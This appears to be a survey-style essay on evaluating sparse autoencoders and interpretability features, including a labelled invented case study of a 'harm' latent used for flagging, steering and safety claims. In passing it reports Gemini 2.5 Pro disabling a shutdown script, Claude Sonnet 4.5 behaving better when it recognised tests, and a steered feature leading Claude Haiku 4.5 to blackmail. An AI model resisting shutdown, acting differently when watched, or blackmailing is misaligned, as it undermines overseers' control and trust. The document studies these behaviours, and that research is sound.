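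Benchmarks for capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning often correlated as strongly with benchmarks for a different concept as with benchmarks for the same one. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly with each other. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, affected the correlation more than a shared concept did. One widely reported bias score, BBQ-accuracy, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

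Desai and colleagues caution that a weak correlation within a group does not prove that any benchmark is invalid, because two benchmarks may define "bias" differently and each measure its own version well. The same caution applies to scores for dictionaries. In the studies below, SAEs replace the 53 models, and tests of SAEs replace the benchmarks.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare SAEs on more than reconstruction. Its eight tests cover four abilities:

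- *Reconstruction:* loss recovered.
- *Interpretability:* the automated interpretability score.
- *Concept detection:* sparse probing and absorption.
- *Disentanglement*, meaning whether different concepts have separate latents: RAVEL, SCR, TPP and an unlearning test, which suppresses latents to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while preserving its other knowledge.

They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 values ranged from 20 to 1,000. The table shows the main patterns for Gemma-2-2B.

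| Change to the SAE | Scores that tend to improve | Scores that tend to get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer active latents | Interpretability | Reconstruction, RAVEL, TPP, absorption |
| A larger dictionary | Reconstruction, interpretability | Absorption and, for most designs, SCR |
| Matryoshka instead of BatchTopK | Absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR, TPP | Reconstruction, slightly |

Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest case of disagreement. At L0 values of 40 to 200 they did best on five of the eight tests, but a researcher who chose by reconstruction alone would have rejected them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends dropping two of those five tests, SCR and TPP, but they also did best on the other three. Their advantage often disappeared at L0 values above 200, and on SCR it did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this smaller model represents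 the tested concepts too weakly.

They decline to combine the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide such trade-offs.

Zhang and Wang calculated rank correlations between the tests for 246 SAEs from this collection. Loss recovered and interpretability correlated at −0.66 overall and at −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries. In the table, a larger dictionary improves both scores, but Zhang and Wang ranked SAEs only against others of the same size and for the same model. Such SAEs still differ in L0, and activating more latents improves reconstruction while often reducing interpretability. The two scores therefore tend to rise together as dictionaries grow and to move in opposite directions as L0 changes.

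The RAVEL score correlated at 0.97 with loss recovered. This counts against RAVEL, which is supposed to measure whether attributes have separate latents but ranked these SAEs almost exactly as reconstruction did. Zhang and Wang suggest the scores correlate because an edit made through an SAE cannot work if the SAE has lost the attribute. L0 may also contribute, since raising it improves both scores. Someone who took RAVEL as a measure of usefulness could cite the same correlation as strong evidence for reconstruction.

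### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs at six levels of sparsity for each of three language models, with about 16,000 latents per SAE. They measured interpretability with SAEBench and steering with AxBench.

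They measured agreement with Kendall's rank coefficient, which looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether the two scores put the pair in the same order. If no scores are tied,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose four SAEs have these ranks:

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
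| D | 4 | 3 |

The two scores rank four of the six pairs in the same order and the other two (A and B, and C and D) in opposite orders, so $\tau$ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation $\tau$ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there were few ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The interpretability score is therefore a poor way to choose an SAE for steering, though better than choosing at random.

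The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs.

| Approximate L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each of these values comes from only 15 SAEs. If the two scores were unrelated, chance would often give values between about −0.37 and 0.37, so only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero. The downward trend is suggestive, but the negative values are not good evidence that interpretable latents steer worse in dense SAEs.

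Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 on a scale from 0 to 2. They report that interpretability and usefulness were no longer correlated after this selection ($\tau$ = −0.07).

However, that −0.07 is the correlation between interpretability and the *percentage gain* in steering, not the steering score itself. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The first gains 200% and the second 100%, although the second steers better both before and after. The result therefore shows that SAEs with higher interpretability scores did not have larger percentage gains from selection, but not whether they still steered better afterwards.

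### Why the correlation might be weak

A correlation of 0.298 has several possible explanations, and they have different consequences for anyone choosing an SAE.

The two scores may measure different things. Steering uses the decoder directions, which the interpretability score ignores, as Chanin's shuffling test showed. Guo and colleagues' proof about activity and edits also supports this explanation. If it is right, the weak correlation exists only because some SAEs are better than others in both respects, and better scoring would not make it strong.

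Noise in the scores could also weaken the correlation. If both scores follow a normal distribution, a $\tau$ of 0.298 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of sin(0.298 × 90°), or about 0.45. For the true correlation to be perfect, the product of the two scores' reliabilities would have to be 0.45², or about 0.20. If the interpretability score had a reliability of 0.9, the steering score's would have to be about 0.23. That is low but conceivable, because average steering scores before selection were close to zero, so the differences between SAEs may depend on the few latents that steered at all. Less extreme noise could still hide a moderately strong relation. Testing each SAE's steering several times, with new latents and instructions, would show how much noise there is.

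A third possibility is a restricted range. Height helps in basketball, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it predicts performance much less well. Suppose interpretability and steering correlate at 0.6 over all the latents in a dictionary, and a researcher keeps only the most interpretable tenth. With normal distributions, the standard deviation of interpretability falls to $u$ = 0.41 of its original value, and the correlation becomes

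$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.41}{\sqrt{0.64 + 0.06}} \approx 0.29$$

This cannot explain the main result in Wang and colleagues' study, because they sampled latents at random before testing them, but it would affect any correlation calculated on latents chosen for their steering effect. The SAEs may also cover a narrow range, since all 90 were trained with standard methods and have the same number of latents. Adding some deliberately bad SAEs would probably raise the correlation, but it wouldn't make it easier to choose between two good ones.

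Sparsity may also affect both scores. If sparser SAEs are both more interpretable and better for steering, the two scores will tend to agree even if they are otherwise unrelated. Sparsity can also create disagreement by improving one score and worsening the other, as with interpretability and reconstruction in SAEBench. In Wang and colleagues' data, the average $\tau$ within the six sparsity levels was 0.17 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.36), compared with 0.298 overall. Sparsity may therefore account for some of the agreement, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure. Each level also mixes SAEs for three language models, so differences between the models could account for some of the remaining agreement. Holding both sparsity and model constant would leave only five SAEs in each group.

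The data rule out selection of latents as the cause of the 0.298 correlation and give weak evidence about sparsity. They cannot show whether the correlation reflects a real difference between the two constructs or noise in the steering score. The best evidence for a real difference comes from experiments that change the decoder directions.

### Other comparisons on the same dictionaries

Several newer studies also find that reconstruction is a poor guide to other qualities. The most extreme case is in *D-Scope* (2026), which trained SAEs on image generators. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its latents had been active in the last 256,000 tokens of training. That SAE would be nearly useless for browsing a large collection of features.

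*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared the combined effects of several latents in six SAEs at the same place in one model. Across three tasks, reconstruction error had correlations between −0.11 and 0.03 with two kinds of mistake about these combined effects, while a measure of how far the latents' separate effects fail to add up had correlations of 0.20 to 0.43. This fits Deshpande's proof that equal reconstruction errors can do different damage. But each correlation pools 1,800 results (300 prompts for each SAE), so it may be better evidence about differences between prompts than about which SAE to choose.

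*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the automated interpretability score to vision models. A model captions each patch of an image, and a language model uses the captions to describe a latent and predict its activity. The resulting score did not correlate with reconstruction, with measures of the dictionary's structure, or with an existing score for how similar a latent's images are. These other measures did not correlate with one another either. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a user study, but the captions add another source of error, which could have weakened the score's correlations and so explain part of the result.

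Theory also gives a reason to expect disagreement even when sparsity is fixed. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) cites work by Mencattini and colleagues on a trade-off in which an SAE can reconstruct better by letting each latent mix several concepts. In the synthetic data in *Sparse but Wrong*, for example, a dictionary of mixed features had a lower error than the correct one.

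Some studies find agreement. In *MedSAE* (2025), a study of a medical image model, SAEs with better reconstruction tended to have latents that correlated more strongly with particular classes. Beyond a certain level of sparsity, though, the latents became less specific again. This suggests that reconstruction can help identify poor SAEs even if it cannot rank good ones.

Klotz and colleagues tested how well latents match human labels and how they respond when one concept in an image changes, and found that the two results were positively correlated. This agreement is informative because the second test can detect latents that match a concept only through the background or another accidental clue. However, larger dictionaries improved the match with labels but tended to worsen the response to changes. Having more latents to choose from inflates the match score, so the researchers also subtract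 the score of an untrained SAE.

Individual latents can show a different pattern from whole dictionaries. *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used latents to group companies and found that those important to many groups were more interpretable than the rest. Among the top 1%, 80% were interpretable. Zhang and Wang, however, found that latents that dominate the total activation were slightly harder to describe than the rest. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of importance. A latent can have large values on most inputs without helping to tell one company from another.

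## Weighing the evidence for a particular use

Reconstruction, labels and tasks can support different conclusions about the same dictionary, and interpretability researchers disagree about which evidence should decide. Some would go by performance on tasks. Others think this rewards methods for working but doesn't show why they work. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists these "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches among six research orientations.

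### Usefulness or understanding

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete account of how neural networks work. The team now wants every project to have a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a more distant goal. A proxy task is good only if success on it would change a researcher's mind about that progress.

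Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024 the team measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Some new designs scored better, but they couldn't say how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would let anyone do. They learned more by predicting that sparse probes would generalise better than ordinary ones, because that prediction could turn out to be wrong. It was wrong in their 2025 experiment on harmful requests.

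Results on a task with a strong baseline are less likely to mislead than labels or reconstruction scores. A label can sound right on a network with random weights, and a dictionary of mixed features can reconstruct better than a correct one, but a classifier that misses harmful requests fails at its task whatever its developers believe about it. The baseline also shows whether a simpler method would work as well. In one of the team's projects, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its activations.

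*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that such comparisons select for the wrong thing. Research on a model's internals has drawbacks that black-box methods avoid, so putting both through the same test keeps whatever passes, "not whatever produced understanding". Also, nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't foreseen. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one original motive for this research was to anticipate problems in models that didn't exist yet. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post imagines Newton or Darwin having to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world.

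Full understanding may also be closer than DeepMind's team thought. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons without training a dictionary. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron) had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also argues that researchers misread the famous early examples of superposition. If so, the main reason for training SAEs is much weaker. Studying neurons would also remove the doubt that an SAE latent might not match anything the network uses, since neurons are certainly part of the network. But a neuron's label would still need testing, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one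 counts.

Nanda and colleagues accept some of the objections to their view. They warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by recognising only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. They agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. They also reply that a task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it. Anyone who claims to understand a mechanism should likewise be able to make a falsifiable prediction.

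People who want a full account of the mechanism use a demanding test, in which the explanation replaces the part of the network it explains. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that SAEs did badly on this test. As in Gao and colleagues' test on GPT-4, inserting just one SAE usually lowered performance at least as much as a 90% cut in training compute would, and studying a circuit requires SAEs at several layers. Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs, and guessed that they could be useful anyway.

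People who judge features by task performance and people who judge them by mechanism both want predictions that can fail, but they disagree about which predictions matter. If a company can measure success directly on the cases it cares about, it should judge the features by that measure. Evidence about mechanism matters more when those cases are still in the future, or when nobody can observe the right answer.

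Some practical successes also depend on a claim about mechanism, including the one Nanda and colleagues use to introduce their approach. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for "evaluation awareness", and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The 8% figure is a good estimate of the model's behaviour outside tests only if the subtraction removed its awareness of being tested and did little else. A task score can't establish this, because nobody knows the true rate outside tests to compare it with.

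Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the pragmatic direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is that investigations of real incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems, often depend on what the model was "thinking". This second reason is a practical need for explanations, so understanding models still matters under the new priorities.

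A recent Anthropic tool combines several kinds of evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards only reconstruction, but their evaluation includes a practical task in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines. But *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model can invent thoughts. These problems are tolerable if the description is a lead that someone will check by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their case studies, but serious if someone presents it as proof.

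### Flagging conversations for review

The same contrast appears when one latent has several possible uses. Suppose the company from the earlier example has finished testing its latent labelled "the user is asking for something harmful". It could use the latent to flag conversations for human review, to steer its chat model, or to explain in a safety assessment why the model refused certain requests. The company's test results are all invented for this example.

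| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Detection | Latent active on 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and 100 of 10,000 harmless conversations |
| Baseline | A linear probe with the same labels and false-alarm rate finds 820 of the 1,000 |
| Polite wording | Latent active on 54 of the 100 harmful requests in polite language |
| Steering | Refusals rise from 80% to 92% of harmful requests, and from 2% to 12% of harmless ones |
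| Random directions of equal size | Refusals rise to 81% and 3% |
| An added instruction in the prompt | Refusals rise to 90% and 3% |
| Ablating the latent | The model still refuses 760 of the 800 harmful requests it refused before |
| Ablating another latent, "declining to help" | The model still refuses 240 of the 800 |

An argument for flagging, laid out in Kane's manner, has four links:

1. The labels on the test conversations are right. Reviewers who apply the company's definition separately should mostly agree.
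2. The detection and false-alarm rates hold for the company's real traffic. The test conversations should therefore come from that traffic.
3. The rates will continue to hold when users change their wording. This needs tests on new jailbreaks and on requests in unusual styles.
4. Reviewing the flagged conversations is worth the effort, and a simpler method would not do as well. This needs the number of flags that would be right in practice, and a baseline.

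None of these links requires the model to use the latent. The label doesn't have to be exactly right, although a wrong label makes the third link harder to trust.

The second link is hard to support. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, people would have to read about a million random conversations to find 1,000 harmful ones. The company will probably collect them from user reports instead, and reported requests may be easier to detect than unreported ones.

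The fourth link depends on the base rate, meaning the share $p$ of conversations that are harmful. If $d$ is the share of harmful conversations that the latent detects and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

With 90% detection, 1% false alarms and one harmful conversation in 1,000, a million conversations would divide up like this:

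| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, or about 8%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, 99% of the same latent's flags would be correct.

Catching more of the harmful conversations would hardly help, because even if the latent caught them all, only 9% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%, but it takes a lot of data to show that the rate is that low. If the latent raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit with 95% confidence), and then only 23% of its flags would be right.

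Still, 8% is a useful result for human review. Reviewers who picked conversations at random would have to read about 900,000 to find 900 harmful ones, and the latent cuts this to 10,890. It also finds clearly more than the linear probe does, unlike the latents in DeepMind's experiment. The company is therefore justified in using the latent for review, if it can afford that many reviews. But automatically suspending every flagged user would punish about eleven innocent users for each guilty one, so the company would not be justified in doing that.

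A language model could check the flagged conversations first. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false alarms, 63% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if the latent and the language model both react to violent words, the language model will keep many of the false alarms.

The result for polite requests weakens the third link. The latent will often miss requests from users who learn to ask politely, so the company should keep testing it on recent conversations and look for another way to catch such requests.

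### Steering the model

The company now considers adding the latent's direction to the model's activations to make the model refuse more harmful requests. This is a good idea only if the edit increases those refusals by more than any equally large edit would, leaves ordinary answers nearly unchanged, and works better than simpler methods.

The results suggest that the first two requirements are met. Steering raised refusals of harmful requests by 12 percentage points, compared with 1 for random directions. The third requirement is not met, because steering also made the model refuse another 10% of harmless requests. Over a million conversations, steering would stop 120 more harmful requests and turn away 99,900 more harmless ones.

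Steering only the flagged conversations would do less damage. The table's figures depend on the assumption that these conversations respond like those in the test. That is optimistic, because harmless conversations that get flagged probably look more harmful than average.

| Method, on flagged conversations only | Extra harmful requests refused | Extra harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 108 | 999 |
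| Added instruction | 90 | 100 |

Steering would stop 18 more harmful requests than the instruction but would also cause about 900 more mistaken refusals, so the company should use the instruction. The latent's good record as a detector doesn't change this, since detecting a concept and controlling it usually require different latents.

The steering results could still justify a different use. A researcher could use the direction to produce refusals for study, since refusing harmless requests would matter much less in an experiment.

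### Citing the latent as the reason for a refusal

Finally, the company wants to state in a safety assessment that the model refused these requests because it recognised them as harmful. Its evidence is that the latent was active. Readers will probably conclude that the model will also refuse untested kinds of harmful requests, so this use needs more support than the other two.

| Link in the argument | Evidence it needs | Invented result | Verdict |
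|---|---|---|---|
| The latent was active when the model refused | Its values on those requests | Active on 730 of 800 | Mostly holds |
| It responds to harm, not to something that often comes with harm | Near misses, such as polite harmful requests and violent words in harmless ones | Active on 54 of 100 polite harmful requests | Doubtful |
| The refusals depended on it | Ablation on the same requests, keeping the reconstruction error | 760 of 800 still refused | Not supported |
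| The effect used the model's normal route | Tests of separate pathways and of rival latents | None on pathways; a rival latent has a much larger effect | Not supported |
| The same mechanism will operate on new kinds of request | Predictions made in advance, then tested | None | Unknown |

The company can justify using this latent to flag conversations, but it can't justify this sentence. It could truthfully write that the latent was active on 91% of the requests the model refused.

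The ablation doesn't prove the latent is irrelevant, since other latents may be redundant with it. If ablating the whole group stopped most refusals, the assessment could name the group, provided it also stated the assumptions Lin and Liu ask for.

Ablating the "declining to help" latent stopped 70% of the refusals, but that latent may represent the decision to refuse, whatever the reason for it. If so, citing it instead would explain very little about why the model refused.

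Preliminary work on a real model comes closer to what the assessment needs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, roughly chance. They found that "harm detection" features interacted with "refusal" features to draw the model's attention away from the right answer. Steering against a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This is much better evidence than activity alone, because the researchers proposed a specific mechanism and changed the behaviour by intervening on it. An assessment could cite this result for two-choice questions, but open-ended refusals might work differently.

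Labels are a poor way to choose which feature to cite. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features for "green" in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. They had similar descriptions, and both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature mattered only when the question asked for green's hex value, the code for a colour on a web page.

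The researchers collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features and asked a language model to guess which feature in each group would change the output. They scored its guesses from 0 (perfect) to 1, with 0.5 expected by chance.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
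| Activating texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The researchers chose features with similar descriptions, which partly explains the poor scores in the first two rows, and there were only ten groups. But a safety assessment could easily encounter similarly described features. In an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, the same team found several features related to "desperation", but only one of them made the model resort to blackmail in a test when steered. Someone who picked a feature by its label could have cited or monitored the wrong one.

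Other results could have justified the explanation but not the alarm. Suppose a latent is active only on requests about weapons, which make up 30% of harmful requests. Ablating it stops nearly all refusals of those requests and changes nothing else, and further tests rule out rival latents and other routes. This latent would be a very good explanation of why the model refuses to help with weapons, but an alarm based on it would miss the other 70% of harmful requests.

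### The mechanistic validity framework

The mechanistic validity framework applies standards from several sciences to claims about a neural network's internals. Its *Case Study* of SAE features uses five "lenses": philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability itself. The pharmacology lens treats steering like a drug and includes questions about dose and side effects.

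*Case Study* grades the claim that SAE features are real units that the model uses in its computation. The overall grade across all five lenses is "weak". Most features in any dictionary get the lowest verdict, "Proposed", while the strongest come close to the next one, "Causally suggestive". The paper bases these verdicts on missing evidence and allows that many features may be real. The verdicts matter for the sentence in the safety assessment but have little bearing on flagging, which doesn't require the model to use the latent.

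Several criteria are marked "not tested". As general statements about research on SAEs, most of these entries are wrong or out of date.

| Entry marked "not tested" | Published evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does editing a feature change only the intended behaviour? | Mueller and colleagues found that combined side effects were usually larger than the intended effect; AxBench also rated fluency and instruction following | Tested, with mostly poor results |
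| Is a feature inactive on close non-matches? | Klotz and colleagues used pairs of images that differ in one attribute; McCann proposed a similar test for text | Partly tested |
| Do results agree across different interventions? | Guo and colleagues found that the latent with the strongest effect usually differs between small and very large edits | Tested; strength matters |
| Do features keep their properties with other data or layers? | Van der Ben and colleagues found that description scores change greatly with the corpus | Partly tested |
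| Does the same feature exist in other models? | Gallifant and colleagues predicted a large model's correctness from a small model's latents, but did not match individual features | Mostly open |

Filling in these entries does little to improve the overall verdict, because some of the results are bad. But "not tested" and "tested and failed" call for different responses. Anyone who wants to rely on an untested feature should run the test. If the feature has failed, they should drop the claim or narrow it.

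*Case Study* is too harsh in two places. It calls the main evidence for labels circular, because the texts used to confirm a label are the same ones used to write it. That is fair for lists of top examples, but in detection and simulation tests a judge makes predictions about other passages. It also says that two training runs produce dictionaries with little in common. This fits Paulo and Belrose's result for Llama 3 8B, but about half the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' study of GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run.

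Unreliable measurements limit what anyone can conclude. But the company's alarm only requires this particular latent to flag the same conversations every time, regardless of what another training run would produce.

### What a report on a feature should state

A good report shows which uses the evidence does and doesn't support. The right-hand column gives example entries for using the harm latent as an alarm, and these details are also invented.

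| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim and the intended use | The latent is active on harmful requests, and we use it to choose conversations for human review. We make no claim about why the model refuses. |
| The exact object | Latent 8,214 of a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, at layer 20 of the chat model |
| How the researchers found it | Best of 40 latents with descriptions that mention harm, chosen on separate data |
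| The test data | 1,000 harmful requests from user reports and 10,000 harmless conversations from one week's traffic; two reviewers agreed on 94% of them (kappa 0.71) |
| Results, with margins of error | Detection 90% (88–92%); false alarms 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) |
| Results at the real base rate | With one harmful conversation in 1,000, about 8% of flags are right |
| Baselines, with the same labels and tuning | A linear probe detects 82% at the same false-alarm rate |
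| Controls for what training contributed | The best latent from an SAE with a random encoder, chosen in the same way, detects 35% |
| Repeats | Detection was 89–91% in five fresh samples; four of five retrained SAEs had a matching latent |
| Interventions and side effects, if the claim is causal | Not needed for this use; ablation left 95% of refusals in place |
| Known failures | Detects only 54% of politely worded harmful requests |
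| What remains untested | Languages other than English; conversations longer than 20 turns |
| What would end the use | Fewer than 5% of flags right in any month |
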